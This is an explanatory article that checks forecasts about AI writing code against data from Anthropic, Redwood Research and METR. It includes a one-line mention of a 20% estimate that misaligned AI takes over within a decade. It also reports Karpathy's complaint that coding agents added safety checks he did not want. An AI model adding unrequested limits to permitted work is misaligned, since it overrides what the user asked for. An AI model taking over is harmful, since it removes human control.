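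Musk predicted that AI would skip source code and directly produce the binary, the file a compiler normally makes from it, "probably by the end of this year". If that happened, there would be no lines of code from which to calculate AI's share, and engineers could no longer review changes by reading the code.

Software development has since moved in the opposite direction. The pull requests that agents open on GitHub still overwhelmingly propose changes to source code and other readable files. Even at the meeting, one of xAI's coding leads was more cautious than Musk, saying that people still had to review the models' work and give feedback.

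In June, Musk predicted "Stockfish-level coding" by the end of 2026, according to Basenor's *Musk Predicts AI Will Hit Stockfish-Level Coding by End of 2026* (2026). Stockfish is a chess program that no human can beat. The Free Press Journal later reported that he expected AI to match or exceed people in nearly all digital work, including coding, by the end of 2027. These newer forecasts do not replace the one he made in February, which should still be judged by its original deadline.

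### Ninety percent in three to six months

Amodei's March 2025 forecast is the most testable of the group because it had a number and a short deadline. He made it in answer to a question about jobs, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He immediately added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, make the overall design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He expected people to become more productive as long as AI was bad at some of these tasks, but he thought AI would eventually take over these "little islands" of human work too.

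Amodei spoke of "the code", without limiting it to Anthropic, so he most naturally meant all code, and if so he was badly wrong. Sonar's survey average for 2025 was only 42%. Even Google, which builds some of the best models and has every reason to use them, was at 75% in April 2026, a month after his date for essentially all code. Agents' share of GitHub's pull requests was just over 40% that September. That understates AI's share of the code, since people surely used AI in many of the others, but it isn't evidence that nearly everyone had stopped writing code themselves.

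Amodei later defended the forecast mainly by pointing to his own company. In September 2025, when the six months were up, he said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. In October he told Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he answered "on many teams" and "not uniformly". News articles repeated the claim without these qualifications.

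Redwood Research examined this claim and estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged code. The estimate included extra code that nobody would have written without AI, but excluded scripts that people run once and code that models produce in bulk during training. These rules were fairly generous to Amodei, since they counted code of little value in full. Redwood still concluded that only a minority of teams had reached about 90%. An Anthropic employee had given the 90% figure at a conference, and Redwood called that statement "straightforwardly false".

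Redwood's evidence was indirect, but its author was no sceptic about AI and put the chance that misaligned systems take over the world within ten years at about 20%. He had also expected Amodei's forecast to fail. He estimated that Amodei would have scored a little over one bit worse than him under the logarithmic scoring rule, which is a modest penalty. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei had called the forecast true without clearly retracting that claim. It advised readers to trust Anthropic's precise written figures over its chief executive's offhand remarks.

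### Anthropic's own figure

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, as of May, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that the company merged. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, its coding agent. In a footnote, Anthropic explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also include scripts and experimental code.

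The 80% figure is conservative. Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and ordinary software tools generated some of the lines it didn't attribute to Claude. Suppose exactly 80 of every 100 merged lines were traceable to Claude. If 11 of the other 20 came from such tools and were excluded from the total, Claude's share would be 80 out of 89, or 90%. It would also be 90% if Claude wrote 10 of those 20 lines but Anthropic couldn't trace them. Either is possible, so Anthropic may have passed 90% by May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. Redwood had guessed that it would take nine to fifteen months.

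Amodei's forecast did better on Redwood's broader measure, which included throwaway scripts and put AI's share of code closer to 90% in autumn 2025. It would then be about right or only slightly late. But he didn't mention throwaway scripts, and most people who heard "90 percent of the code" would not have been thinking of them.

His twelve-month forecast is harder to score because he said "may", which is compatible with almost any outcome. In May 2026, two months after the twelve months ended, up to a fifth of Anthropic's merged code still could not be attributed to Claude. The share that could be attributed was therefore well short of "essentially all", although some engineers had stopped writing code altogether. One told the company they had not written any for about five months.

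AI's share of code can reach 80% without people writing any less than before. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of it. If 20% of the 2026 code was not attributed to Claude, that portion was 1.6 times (0.2 × 8) what each engineer had merged a day in 2024. The amount written by hand was lower, because some of that 20% came from Claude or from automatic tools. A team that kept writing the same amount of code by hand would reach a 90% AI share once its agents wrote nine times as much.

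Anthropic said that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstated the productivity gain. Some of the new code was for useful work that people would otherwise have postponed. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

### Six to twelve months for the whole job

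At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said that models might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of what software engineers do from start to finish, though he qualified this with "I think, I don't know." Some of Anthropic's engineers had told him that they no longer wrote code and only edited what the model wrote. Work of that scope would be a much greater achievement than writing 90% of the lines, because it includes the testing, design and coordination that he had left to programmers in his forecast ten months earlier.

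The press turned the forecast into one about jobs. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year* reported his words accurately, but its headline attributed to him a prediction he hadn't made. In September 2026 the forecast circulated again as if it were new. Readers who counted twelve months from then would have put the deadline as late as September 2027, but the period ends on 20 January 2027.

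By June 2026, just before the window opened, AI was not doing the whole job even at Anthropic, where engineers directed Claude and reviewed its code. They had become the bottleneck because they couldn't read changes as fast as Claude produced them. An automated Claude reviewer also checked each change. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old code and found it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. At Amazon, Garman said developers were spending more time "babysitting deployments", meaning watching over new versions as they went live.

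Models have improved since then, and "most" is much easier to reach than "all". Amodei could turn out to be nearly right if he meant most tasks at a leading lab, but six more weeks will not be enough if he meant all the work of software engineers in general.

### Sales pitches and late arrivals

Critics say these forecasts are advertising. All these executives gain if customers and investors believe that AI is about to write most code. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic published its code figures while it was preparing to go public at a value of almost $1 trillion. Redwood noted that Amodei had an incentive to suggest both that his forecast had come true and that AI was progressing faster than it was.

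The charge fits Musk best, since his February meeting was partly a recruitment drive. One speaker asked engineers who write compilers to consider whether their work was "still worth it" and invited them to join xAI's coding team. Musk said he expected Grok, xAI's model, to be state of the art at coding in two to three months. Ten weeks later, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some of his engineers had been slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and that some xAI staff were using Claude.

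The errors also point in one direction. None of the forecasts whose deadlines have passed is known to have come true early, though honest mistakes should fall on both sides. This may be partly because the press reports the boldest forecasts. If an executive had said in 2025 that AI would take ten years to write most code, the forecast would have received little coverage and nobody would be checking it now.

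Amodei's forecasts are harder to dismiss as sales talk. Anthropic published a lower figure for the share of merged code written by AI than he and other leaders had been giving, and it explained why. In the same document, it argued for being able to slow or pause AI development. NDTV also reported that he had begun to soften his warnings about jobs as Anthropic prepared to sell shares, which suggests that frightening forecasts are not always good for business.

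His defenders can also say that he got only the timing wrong. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code rose from a few percent to more than 80% in about fifteen months, so anyone who dismissed the forecast in March 2025 would have been further from the truth than he was. For a student choosing a four-year degree that spring, it hardly mattered whether Anthropic would reach 90% in six months or fifteen. This defence is much weaker for code in general, where the forecast was over a year late by autumn 2026 and probably still hadn't come true.

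It also only weakly supports his forecast about tasks. If Redwood was right to read "three to six months" as a median of four and a half, AI's share of merged code at Anthropic took at least three times that long to reach 90%. If his Davos forecast is off by the same factor, the middle of its range moves from October 2026 to about April 2028. A single case is a poor basis for a correction, though, and the rest of an engineer's job may be harder to automate than the code was, since many of its tasks have no test that a computer can run.

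## Forecasts that AI would only assist programmers

Some sceptics argue that language models only recombine code they have already seen, so they will remain a sophisticated form of autocomplete. Others expect models to code well but predict that companies will still need engineers to decide what to build and to take responsibility for the result.

Simon Willison, an open-source developer known for trying out new AI tools, thinks engineers will still be needed. In October 2025 he thought AI could plausibly write a high percentage of code with "the same or even more humans" involved, according to Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025). Thirteen months later, in *Lenny's Podcast*, Willison (2026) listed many responsibilities of engineers, such as weighing trade-offs and keeping software secure, and said only typing out the code was fading. An agent that could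 turn any clear description into flawless code would be compatible with his forecast but would refute the autocomplete forecast.

### The case that models would stay autocomplete

The oldest argument for the autocomplete forecast is that predicting text is not the same as understanding it. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", which became the best-known phrase for this view. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, applied the idea to programming in July 2024, writing that generative AI "grasps syntax but not meaning", so having it write more code would not fix fragile software. Mind Matters' *AI Is a Long Way From Replacing Software Coders* (2025) based a similar forecast on the claim that models do not know how words relate to the physical world.

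An engineer building a way for an online shop's customers to change their delivery address knows that editing a database does not redirect a van already on the road. An AI model without that knowledge could write code that runs, passes every test, and wrongly tells customers that their parcel will go to the new address. The machine-learning engineer Mikio Braun was worried about such mistakes in spring 2023. He wrote that it took real expertise to spot errors in code that "superficially looks right", and he expected AI to change programming about as much as the programmers' question-and-answer website Stack Overflow had.

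A second argument is that errors pile up over long tasks. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expressed this as a formula in 2023. If a model has a probability *e* of going wrong at each step and never recovers, its chance of completing *n* steps is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With a 1% error rate per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time. LeCun was talking about language models in general, but a long coding task can take hundreds of steps.

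Coding agents can correct many of their own mistakes, which weakens LeCun's argument because it assumes that the model never recovers from one. If an agent repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the agent completes 500 steps 95% of the time. The argument still applies to mistakes that no test exposes, like the one about the van.

The third argument is that pattern matching should fail on unfamiliar code. A model has been trained on the code of thousands of online shops, but not on a particular company's fifteen-year-old system with its own conventions and workarounds.

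In March 2025, the same month as Amodei's forecast of 90%, Marcus (2025) called the idea that coders were on their way out "absurd" in *AI Coding Fantasy meets Pac-Man*. He predicted that AI would help coders as spell-checkers help authors. His evidence was that an AI tool could not correctly reproduce Pac-Man, a game from 1980. He asked how anyone would build a high-quality clone of Zelda, a far more complex game, the following year.

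### Karpathy's change of mind

The best evidence for the argument about unfamiliar code came from Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla. In autumn 2025 he spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that train a small ChatGPT-style model for around $100. In October he told Patel that coding agents had been "not net useful" for the project, according to the transcript in *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits*.

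For example, Karpathy had written his own component for sharing results among chips that train a model together, and the agents kept trying to make him use the one most programmers use. They also added safety checks he did not want and used outdated commands. He found them good at routine code that appears often on the internet, and useful in Rust, a programming language he was still learning. But he said they were "not very good at code that has never been written before", and concluded, "For now, autocomplete is my sweet spot."

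Roytburg (2025) reported in Fortune that the interview had "sent shockwaves through the tech world". Within weeks Karpathy went from writing about 80% of his code by hand in November to leaving about 80% to agents in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. In late December he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", as Business Today (2025) reported. In February 2026 he wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", as Willison (2026) recorded on his blog. That month he also said an agent had built a video analysis dashboard in 30 minutes without help, a job that would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier, according to The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*.

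Karpathy had changed his mind about coding agents, but headlines made the reversal sound broader. The Decoder contrasted his new enthusiasm with his October remark that agents "just don't work". As Willison noted at the time, that remark was about agents that could replace an employee or intern, which Karpathy expected to take about a decade. That forecast is still open. Even in October, he had qualified his view of coding agents with "for now".

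December was also not the turning point for everyone. Armin Ronacher, who created the widely used web framework Flask, recalled in *A Year Of Vibes* (2025) that he had announced in June 2025 that he was using Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". He had left his employer to start a company that year, so he may have been writing more new code and less code that had to fit an unusual existing design. Karpathy later softened his own account, saying in a spring 2026 interview that the tools had been "kind of helpful" before December, according to *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* (Dubach).

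Karpathy had no commercial reason to dismiss agents in October, which makes his change of mind more persuasive. His later praise deserves more caution, because by June 2026 he was working at Anthropic, according to Huxiu's *AI编程引发硅谷两位AI天才激烈争论* (2026). All of this is one programmer's impression of his own work, and such impressions can be badly wrong.

### METR's trial of 16 developers

A 2025 experiment by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, showed how wrong forecasts about AI assistance could be. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already contributed to. The developers averaged five years' experience with their project, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

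Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task, with equal odds. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each took, including changes requested in review. The researchers also asked 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result.

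Everyone expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer with it. The last column below applies each percentage to a task that would take two hours without AI.

| | Change in time with AI | Two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
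| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

A forecast that AI would make no difference would have been off by 19 percentage points, while the two groups of experts were off by almost 60. Even after doing the work, the developers still wrongly believed that AI had made them faster. They were good at judging which tasks would take longest, so their error was specific to the effect of AI.

The researchers examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge of how each project worked. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the slowdown was larger on tasks they knew better. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the others.

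This strongly supported the argument about unfamiliar code, but gave weaker support to the autocomplete forecast as a whole. With only 16 developers, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% slower. The researchers warned against generalising to new projects or to developers who did not know the code, and said future models might well speed up the same developers. They also had early evidence that agents working alone could often write the core of a change correctly, though the agents left out documentation and tests.

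### A follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). The estimate for the original group had moved by 37 percentage points in under a year, although both new intervals include zero.

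METR did not trust these numbers, because the people and tasks most affected by AI were missing. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

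An experiment can miss much of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves him 4% on seven of them and cuts each of the other three to two hours. If he submits only the seven, the measured saving is 4%, but his total time on all ten has fallen from 100 hours to about 73, a saving of about 27%.

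METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour also contributed. Time had become harder to measure too, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than in early 2025, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much. METR's later *Progress Report* (2026) sounded more confident, saying that the data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models.

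The refusals show that developers strongly preferred working with AI, but not that they were faster with it. Some participants in the first trial had said that AI made the work less effortful, and they too believed they were saving time. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to allow for the missing people and tasks by using values chosen to favour AI. It found a speed-up of 20%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Selection could therefore be hiding a substantial gain, but this reanalysis doesn't support the tenfold gains that enthusiasts describe.

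Other methods give larger estimates but have their own problems. Respondents to a May 2026 survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI increased the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026. METR's first trial measured a slowdown during a period that included March 2025, though it studied different people and used a different measure. METR's own staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to estimate how long seven staff members' agent-assisted tasks would have taken without AI. It found time savings of between 1.5x and 13x, which METR regards as a soft upper limit on the real benefit.

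### What the autocomplete forecast got wrong

Doubts about speed do not support the autocomplete forecast, which was about what models could do. The argument from accumulating errors implied that models could not work for long without help. In METR's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models in the 2025 trial, had a time horizon of 60 minutes, meaning it completed half of the tasks that take a skilled person that long. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes, about twelve hours, in February 2026, according to Dubach's *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. METR's test tasks are tidier than most real work, but an autocomplete tool could not do any of them. In April 2026, Karpathy described OpenAI's Codex agent working for an hour to restructure an entire codebase coherently.

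Expert engineers also adopted agents for much more than routine code. Doug Turnbull (2026), who specialises in search software, said in *Why write code in 2026* that AI generated the vast majority of his code. He still wrote some by hand because it kept his attention on how a system works, not because agents were worse at it. Sapunov (2026), in *Nobody here writes code by hand any more*, reported that everyone at his company had stopped writing code by hand, though he had been warning since 2017 that AI would threaten programmers' jobs and was not reluctant to adopt it. People who write about AI are an unusual sample, but a forecast that agents cannot do such work fails if a fair number of experts use them for it every day. The large share of GitHub pull requests that agents now draft suggests that these experts are not isolated cases.

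Marcus's comparison with spell-checkers has therefore held up poorly. In his defense, he argued in Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) that today's agents are not pure language models, because AI companies had quietly added symbolic methods (explicit rules and conventional program logic) to products such as Claude Code. He is partly right, since agents depend heavily on ordinary software that runs code and reports errors, and this may support his broader theory about what language models lack. But his March 2025 forecast was about AI as a tool for programmers, and he made no exception for tools that combine a model with other software.

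### Complaints that have lasted

In spring 2026 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said that "coding is solved". He added that he had not written any code by hand that year (Studdert, 2026, *What Boris Cherny's "coding is solved" statement means for learners*). The slogan annoyed many engineers, and one of the most widely discussed replies was Ewerlöf's *Coding is NOT solved*, published in September 2026. Ewerlöf argued that code had become much cheaper to create, but that most of the cost of software lies in keeping it reliable, secure and maintainable. He also argued that nobody can take responsibility for code they don't understand, and that an AI cannot be held accountable because it cannot be fined or imprisoned.

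Ewerlöf builds products with language models himself, and his essay accepts that people need not read the code of personal tools, prototypes or throwaway automation. Few people who in 2023 expected models to remain autocomplete would have conceded that much. He comes close to the older forecast when he says that coding will be among the last things current models take over, because computers do not tolerate errors of logic. But that intolerance is also one of the things that makes coding easier to automate, since, as he explains, agents succeed by feeding those errors back to the model until most of them are "solved or hidden". The errors that are only hidden support his case better.

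Ewerlöf's essay reached second place on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and drew 476 comments in three days. He called the response overwhelmingly positive, which he thought unusual for the site. The response shows that many engineers share his frustration, though people who comment on such an essay are not a random sample of the profession.

He and Cherny agree more about maintenance than the slogan suggests. In a September remark that Willison (2026) quoted, Cherny said that code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. He listed Anthropic's many automatic tests, reviews and security checks, and warned that without them "you can end up with a mess that is hard to maintain". They disagree more about whether people have to read the code, although a year earlier Cherny had told NPR that an engineer should review every line. Osmani (2026) had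 given the same advice, but withdrew it in *The Code Nobody Reads*, which appeared two days after Ewerlöf's essay. He now thinks agents can do some of the reviewing, provided that a person is still responsible for each decision to ship.

The longest-lasting complaint is that AI code looks right but is not. Braun made it in 2023, and in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey 66% of developers named "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration with AI tools. After changing his mind, Karpathy still reported that agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and that they wrote 1,000-line solutions they could cut to 100 lines when asked. He advised people to "watch them like a hawk" on code that matters.

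Some measurements suggest that these flaws cause problems in practice. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites May 2026 data from the analytics company Faros on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than the gains. Developers could have produced more bugs because they wrote more code, but that explains the rise in incidents per pull request less well, though larger pull requests might account for part of it. *When AI Can Code, What Is Left for Programmers to Do?* (Shah and Oram, 2026) reports that open-source maintainers are also complaining about the burden that AI-assisted programming puts on them.

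The most serious warnings can't be tested yet. George Hotz, the hacker who first unlocked the iPhone, predicted in May 2026 that bringing agents into software development would be one of the costliest mistakes in the industry's history, according to Huxiu. Nedelcu (2026), in *AI Has No Wisdom and Neither Will You*, argued that projects become unmaintainable when their developers stop reading the code, and that bad architecture can take months or years to show. If so, it may be too early to tell whether the code that agents have written since December 2025 has done such harm.

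Many sceptics now say instead that writing code was never the hard part. Mastykarz (2026), in *"Coding is solved" misses the point*, grants that AI is increasingly solving well-specified coding problems, but argues that most of the work in a large organisation is something else. Rašić (2026), in *"Code was never the hard part" is an insult to all programmers*, asks why companies then paid programmers so much and tested their coding so hard in interviews. His question is difficult for anyone who adopted this view only after agents became good at coding, though Willison and others held it earlier.

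One precise prediction from the sceptics is still open. Marcus had predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, and Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) included this task in a wager they offered to Musk. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) includes the same task in a bet that ends two years sooner. Few human teams could meet a literal "bug-free" standard. The creator of a prediction market on the 2029 version, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, called that standard untestable and added the word "reasonably", which could decide who was right.

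## Forecasts extrapolated from the length of tasks AI can complete

Since March 2025, many of the most widely discussed forecasts about AI and coding have extrapolated from a single trend. Researchers at METR found that the time horizons of the best models, meaning the length of tasks they can complete, had grown exponentially for six years, and projected what would follow if that growth continued. Anyone can recompute this forecast from METR's data, whereas executives' guesses and programmers' impressions of new tools are hard to check. The forecast covers only tasks, not jobs or the share of code written by AI.

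### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and West's team set out the method in five steps in Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*:

1. They assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster.
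2. They timed skilled people, who had about five years' relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
3. They ran each model on each task about eight times and recorded whether it passed or failed.
4. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts its chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length, and read off the length at which that chance is 50%.
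5. They plotted these lengths against the models' release dates and fitted a straight line to their logarithms.

The curve in the fourth step is a logistic function:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the task's length, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero, so the chance of success is one half. For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 (using natural logarithms), the formula gives an 80% chance on a 12-minute task and a 20% chance on a five-hour one. That slope is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%.

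A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning an agent on a task it has failed therefore often doesn't help.

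### From seven months to 3.6

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had tested by March 2025, had one of about an hour. Kwa and colleagues calculated that horizons had doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks," a paper from METR, predicted that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the trend continued and applied to real work. Counting a month as 167 working hours, it expected models to reach that horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. METR also made a more cautious forecast that, even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, agents would complete a large fraction of software tasks that take days or weeks in under a decade. An error of that size would delay the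 forecast by less than two years, because a factor of ten is only 3.3 doublings at seven months each.

The paper noted that growth might have been faster since 2024, and METR's later estimates supported this. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which had 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024.

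Much of that change came from the choice of tasks. On the new set, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line steeper even though the models were the same. METR thought the new tasks were an improvement but acknowledged that the trend depended somewhat on which tasks it used. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

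This set also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used new, harder tasks. The doubling time was now about 3.6 months, and the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people it had tested.

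### How the forecast has done

If a horizon starts at one hour and doubles every *d* months, it reaches 2^(*m*/*d*) hours after *m* months. March 2025 to November 2026 is 20 months, so a seven-month doubling time gives about 7 hours and a four-month one gives 32. Going from one hour to 27 in that time corresponds to a doubling time of 4.2 months. The table shows the same calculation for METR's published trends.

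| Doubling time | Models or report it comes from | Horizon it implies for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | All models, 2019 to early 2025 | 7 hours |
| 143 days | 2024 models only | 19 hours |
| 131 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 report | 47 hours |
| 89 days | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 115 hours |

The seven-month trend was much too slow. The 143-day trend, which Kwa and colleagues calculated from 2024 models, was considerably more accurate. It is a fair test because it used no models released after the forecast period began. The two trends from Time Horizon 1.1 used models released during 2025, so they already included part of what they appear to predict. Their forecasts also depend heavily on the starting year. The trend based on models since 2023 is almost right, but the one based on models since 2024 gives a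 forecast more than four times too high.

This comparison is rough because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different tasks. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on the old tasks. If the old and new tasks were comparable, a rise from 12 hours to 27 in about nine months would mean a doubling time of eight months, more than twice the 3.6 months that METR reports. Either growth slowed sharply after February, or models get lower scores on the new tasks than they would have on the old ones. The second explanation seems more likely, because the January revision changed some models' scores considerably and the old set contained few long tasks.

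The mismatch is unlikely to mean that the seven-month trend was right, though. The horizons measured on the new tasks would have to be almost four times their true length, and the comparison with Opus 4.6 suggests that they are too short.

It is too early to judge the forecast of month-long tasks, but it now looks conservative. Getting from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 more doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would get there around September 2027. Even at the original seven-month doubling time, they would get there around June 2028, near the early end of the range that Kwa and colleagues gave.

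### Forecasters who changed their minds

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought there were reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because labs were greatly increasing the amount of reinforcement learning in training. He wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that this might have produced horizons of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He concluded that AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) was substantially less likely to arrive before 2029 than he had thought.

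Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. But he thought the speed-up could be a one-time jump that came with o3, an OpenAI model released that April. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* predicted that progress would feel relatively steady over the following year.

Part of the disappointing result Greenblatt was reacting to came from METR's old tasks. The horizon on those tasks rose from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 138 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a doubling time of about 126 days. On the January 2026 tasks, the same two models scored 60 and 214 minutes, a doubling time of about 89 days. Greenblatt had reasoned sensibly from the numbers available, but the revision removed much of the apparent slowness.

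He later changed his mind in the other direction. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) explains that Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than he had expected, and that Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again. By then he put the 2025 doubling time at roughly three and a half months. His new optimism was mainly about software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, especially those that need no new ideas.

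Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, changed her forecast even faster. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at around five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Her forecast was higher than that in case the recent, faster trend continued.

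Seven weeks later, in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she called that forecast much too conservative. METR's estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 was more than twice that of a model released two and a half months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not rely on the estimate alone. Of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents had also built a C compiler and converted a large game to run on a different system, projects that would have taken a person weeks or months. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, if they could still be measured.

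METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to the January forecast she abandoned than to her March one. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will be about 35 hours at the end of December, still within her January range. Reaching 100 hours by then would take almost two doublings in six weeks. However, her March forecast was for tasks like those in METR's old set, and the new tasks are harder, so she could have been right about the old set without anyone being able to show it.

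### Objections to the measurements

*How to game the METR plot* pointed out that progress at the frontier in 2025 took place between horizons of one and four hours, where METR's original set had just 14 tasks. With so few tasks, a model that happens to be good at two or three of them can look much more capable than its rivals.

The objection is stronger against comparisons of individual models than against the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues explained that a set that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's horizon, so they trusted the slope of the line more than any point on it. But a slope calculated over a single year depends on a few models and a narrow range of tasks, and January's revision changed the short-run doubling times but barely changed the long-run one.

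The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's time-horizon scale in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight line with a flexible curve and fitted it to METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in this range were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's graph.

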